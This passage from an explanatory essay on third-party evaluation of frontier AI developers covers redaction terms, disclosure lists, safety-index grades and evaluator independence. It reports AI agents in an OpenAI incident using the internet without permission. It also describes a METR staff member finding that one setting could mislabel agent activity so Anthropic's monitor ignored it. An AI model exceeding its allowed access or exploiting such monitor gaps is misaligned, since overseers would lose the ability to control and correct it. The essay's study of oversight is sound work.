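They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. This statement does the developer little harm, because it reveals nothing about the missing material, and readers can use it to judge how far to trust the rest.

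The Hugging Face review stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. But the agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond a basic description of the terms. The evaluators could quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning verbatim, for example, so they paraphrased others. They could still publish their main conclusions, which suggests that evaluators can make a judgement public even when much of the detail behind it is withheld.

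Some developers may want an exit clause that lets them block a report after reading it. Charnock and colleagues think this could encourage more developers to take part, but it would let a developer suppress the worst findings. If the developer still had to announce the review, suspicious readers could treat a missing report as bad news. Customers and other developers would still not know which safeguard to check.

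METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 shows that evaluators can describe a weakness publicly without helping attackers much. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. He found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity so that the monitor ignored it. He also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. Readers learned that the monitoring had serious gaps, but an attacker would have needed access to Anthropic's systems to exploit them.

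### What developers publish now

Evaluators can also check what a developer has chosen to summarise. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) lists what developers should report about models that do important work inside the company, such as research or writing training code. The list covers the models' abilities, uses and safeguards, and the rules for staff. For example, a developer would report how long its models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors.

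The public would get mainly general summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. This protects trade secrets but builds selective public reporting into the system. A developer could truthfully say that humans review "most" important changes when the confidential figure was 51%. An evaluator who had read both versions could say whether the summary was fair without publishing the figure.

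Outsiders already rate developers on their public records. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June:

| Developer | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | B− | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | D− | F |

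The grade for information sharing only loosely indicates how much safety evidence a company publishes, because it also reflects the company's voluntary commitments, its position on regulation and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The experts placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. By the experts' cut-off date, some OpenAI staff had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the company did not disclose this publicly until August. Experts who rely on public documents and survey answers can compare what companies disclose, but they cannot easily tell what companies have left out.

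*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each point would have scored 54%, so developers could have closed much of the gap without inventing new methods. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure promises, which a company may exceed or break, and several developers have since revised their policies.

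#### Tests with safeguards on or off

An accurate test result can still mislead if the developer reports only one version of the test. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from the model, but not what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing with safeguards off shows that worst case, but not how hard it would be for a user to reach it.

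*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrated this with models that are now well out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would have made them look equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% but answered only 45% of the questions correctly. A test of refusals alone would have made it look as safe as o1, although an attacker who got past the safeguards would have learned more from o1.

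Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger them. An evaluator inside the company could test the same model with the safeguards on and off. The evaluator could then report publicly how dangerous the model is without safeguards and how much the safeguards help, without publishing the questions.

### Evaluators and missing evidence

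In an informed-regulator case, an evaluator with access to the file could give the public much of the information it lacks. For example, an evaluator who read Tesla's redacted crash narratives could report how often the driving software had made a mistake before a crash, without describing the software's design. An evaluator could likewise have published a count of short circuits from Guidant's February 2005 report.

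Access to the file is not enough when the sponsor has withheld evidence from it. An AI evaluator who reads only the transcripts a developer selects is in the same position as the experts who voted for aprotinin without seeing Bayer's hospital study.

The auditors in Gujarat avoided this by taking their own samples. Nobody can do that for an incident that is already over, but Wijk and colleagues found a partial substitute. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for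 well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

A small random sample can be a powerful check of this kind. If 3% of the messages came from agents whose transcripts were missing, a sample of 100 would reveal at least one gap about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The check works because each agent left traces in two collections, but OpenAI supplied both, so an agent missing from both would have gone unnoticed. The method also doesn't cover events outside the agreed dates. To investigate either, evaluators need to search the company's records themselves, speak to staff freely and change the questions as they learn more.

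### What independence requires

Being outside the company is only part of independence. The Gujarat auditors were separate firms, but they still wrote what their customers wanted. The table compares the terms of the reformed audits with those of the Hugging Face review.

| Condition | Gujarat after the reform | Hugging Face review |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Researchers, at random | OpenAI |
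| Pay | Flat fee from a central fund, with an accuracy bonus in year two | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Scope | Set by the audit rules | Dates set by OpenAI, questions agreed by both sides |
| Raw records | Auditors took their own samples | Transcripts retrieved by OpenAI, with no access to the main model |
| Right to publish | None, as reports went to the factory and regulator | Yes, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
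| Back-checks | 20% of readings | None in the published terms |

OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis, not as a reward for a favourable report. The more serious pressure came from METR's need for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with developers and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting evaluators. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Auditors in the old Gujarat system had a similar reason to keep their customers happy, though they wanted fees rather than access.

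Charnock and colleagues say evaluators in embedded assessments should control their own reports, declare conflicts of interest and never accept payment that depends on the findings. They also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its rivals. But their seven design questions omit who should choose the evaluator, one of the main things the Gujarat reform changed. A regulator or a jointly funded body could make the choice. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than the 42 audit firms Gujarat could draw on in the first year, but even a random choice among three would stop a developer from always picking the most lenient.

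Back-checks are harder for AI than for pollution, because evaluators can disagree more easily about what a model intended than about how much soot is in a sample. A second team could still analyse a random subset of the same transcripts and publish any differences. Another option is to plant a harmless fault in a monitoring system and see whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for checking inspectors this way.

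Better access is likely, though no developer has yet met all six conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside reviewers permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. He also proposed barring the company from removing findings merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access. METR has asked for more than OpenAI provided in August, including the ability to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under both executives' commitments, as Charnock and colleagues describe them, the developer still chooses the evaluator.

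### Developers' concerns

Developers worry that outsiders in their offices will learn valuable secrets, even by accident, and take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can vet evaluators, log what they open, keep them away from unrelated work and stop them from taking copies home. Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because the developer doesn't have to send access credentials or sensitive files over the internet. Other industries with dangerous secrets manage to host outsiders. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

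Legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes can become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The evaluator can agree to warn the developer of such a demand and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the remaining risk, since a review that could never find anything embarrassing would give the public little assurance.

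Reviews also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, and few evaluators are qualified to do them. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would save some of this time. An incident can take far more time and money than a review. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, though nobody can know whether an earlier review would have prevented it.

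As long as reviews are voluntary, a careful developer that invites evaluators may suffer bad publicity while a careless one avoids it by keeping them out. Developers may also invite evaluators only when they expect good results. A legal duty would reduce both problems. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. But if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have a reason to lie, as they did under Gujarat's old system.
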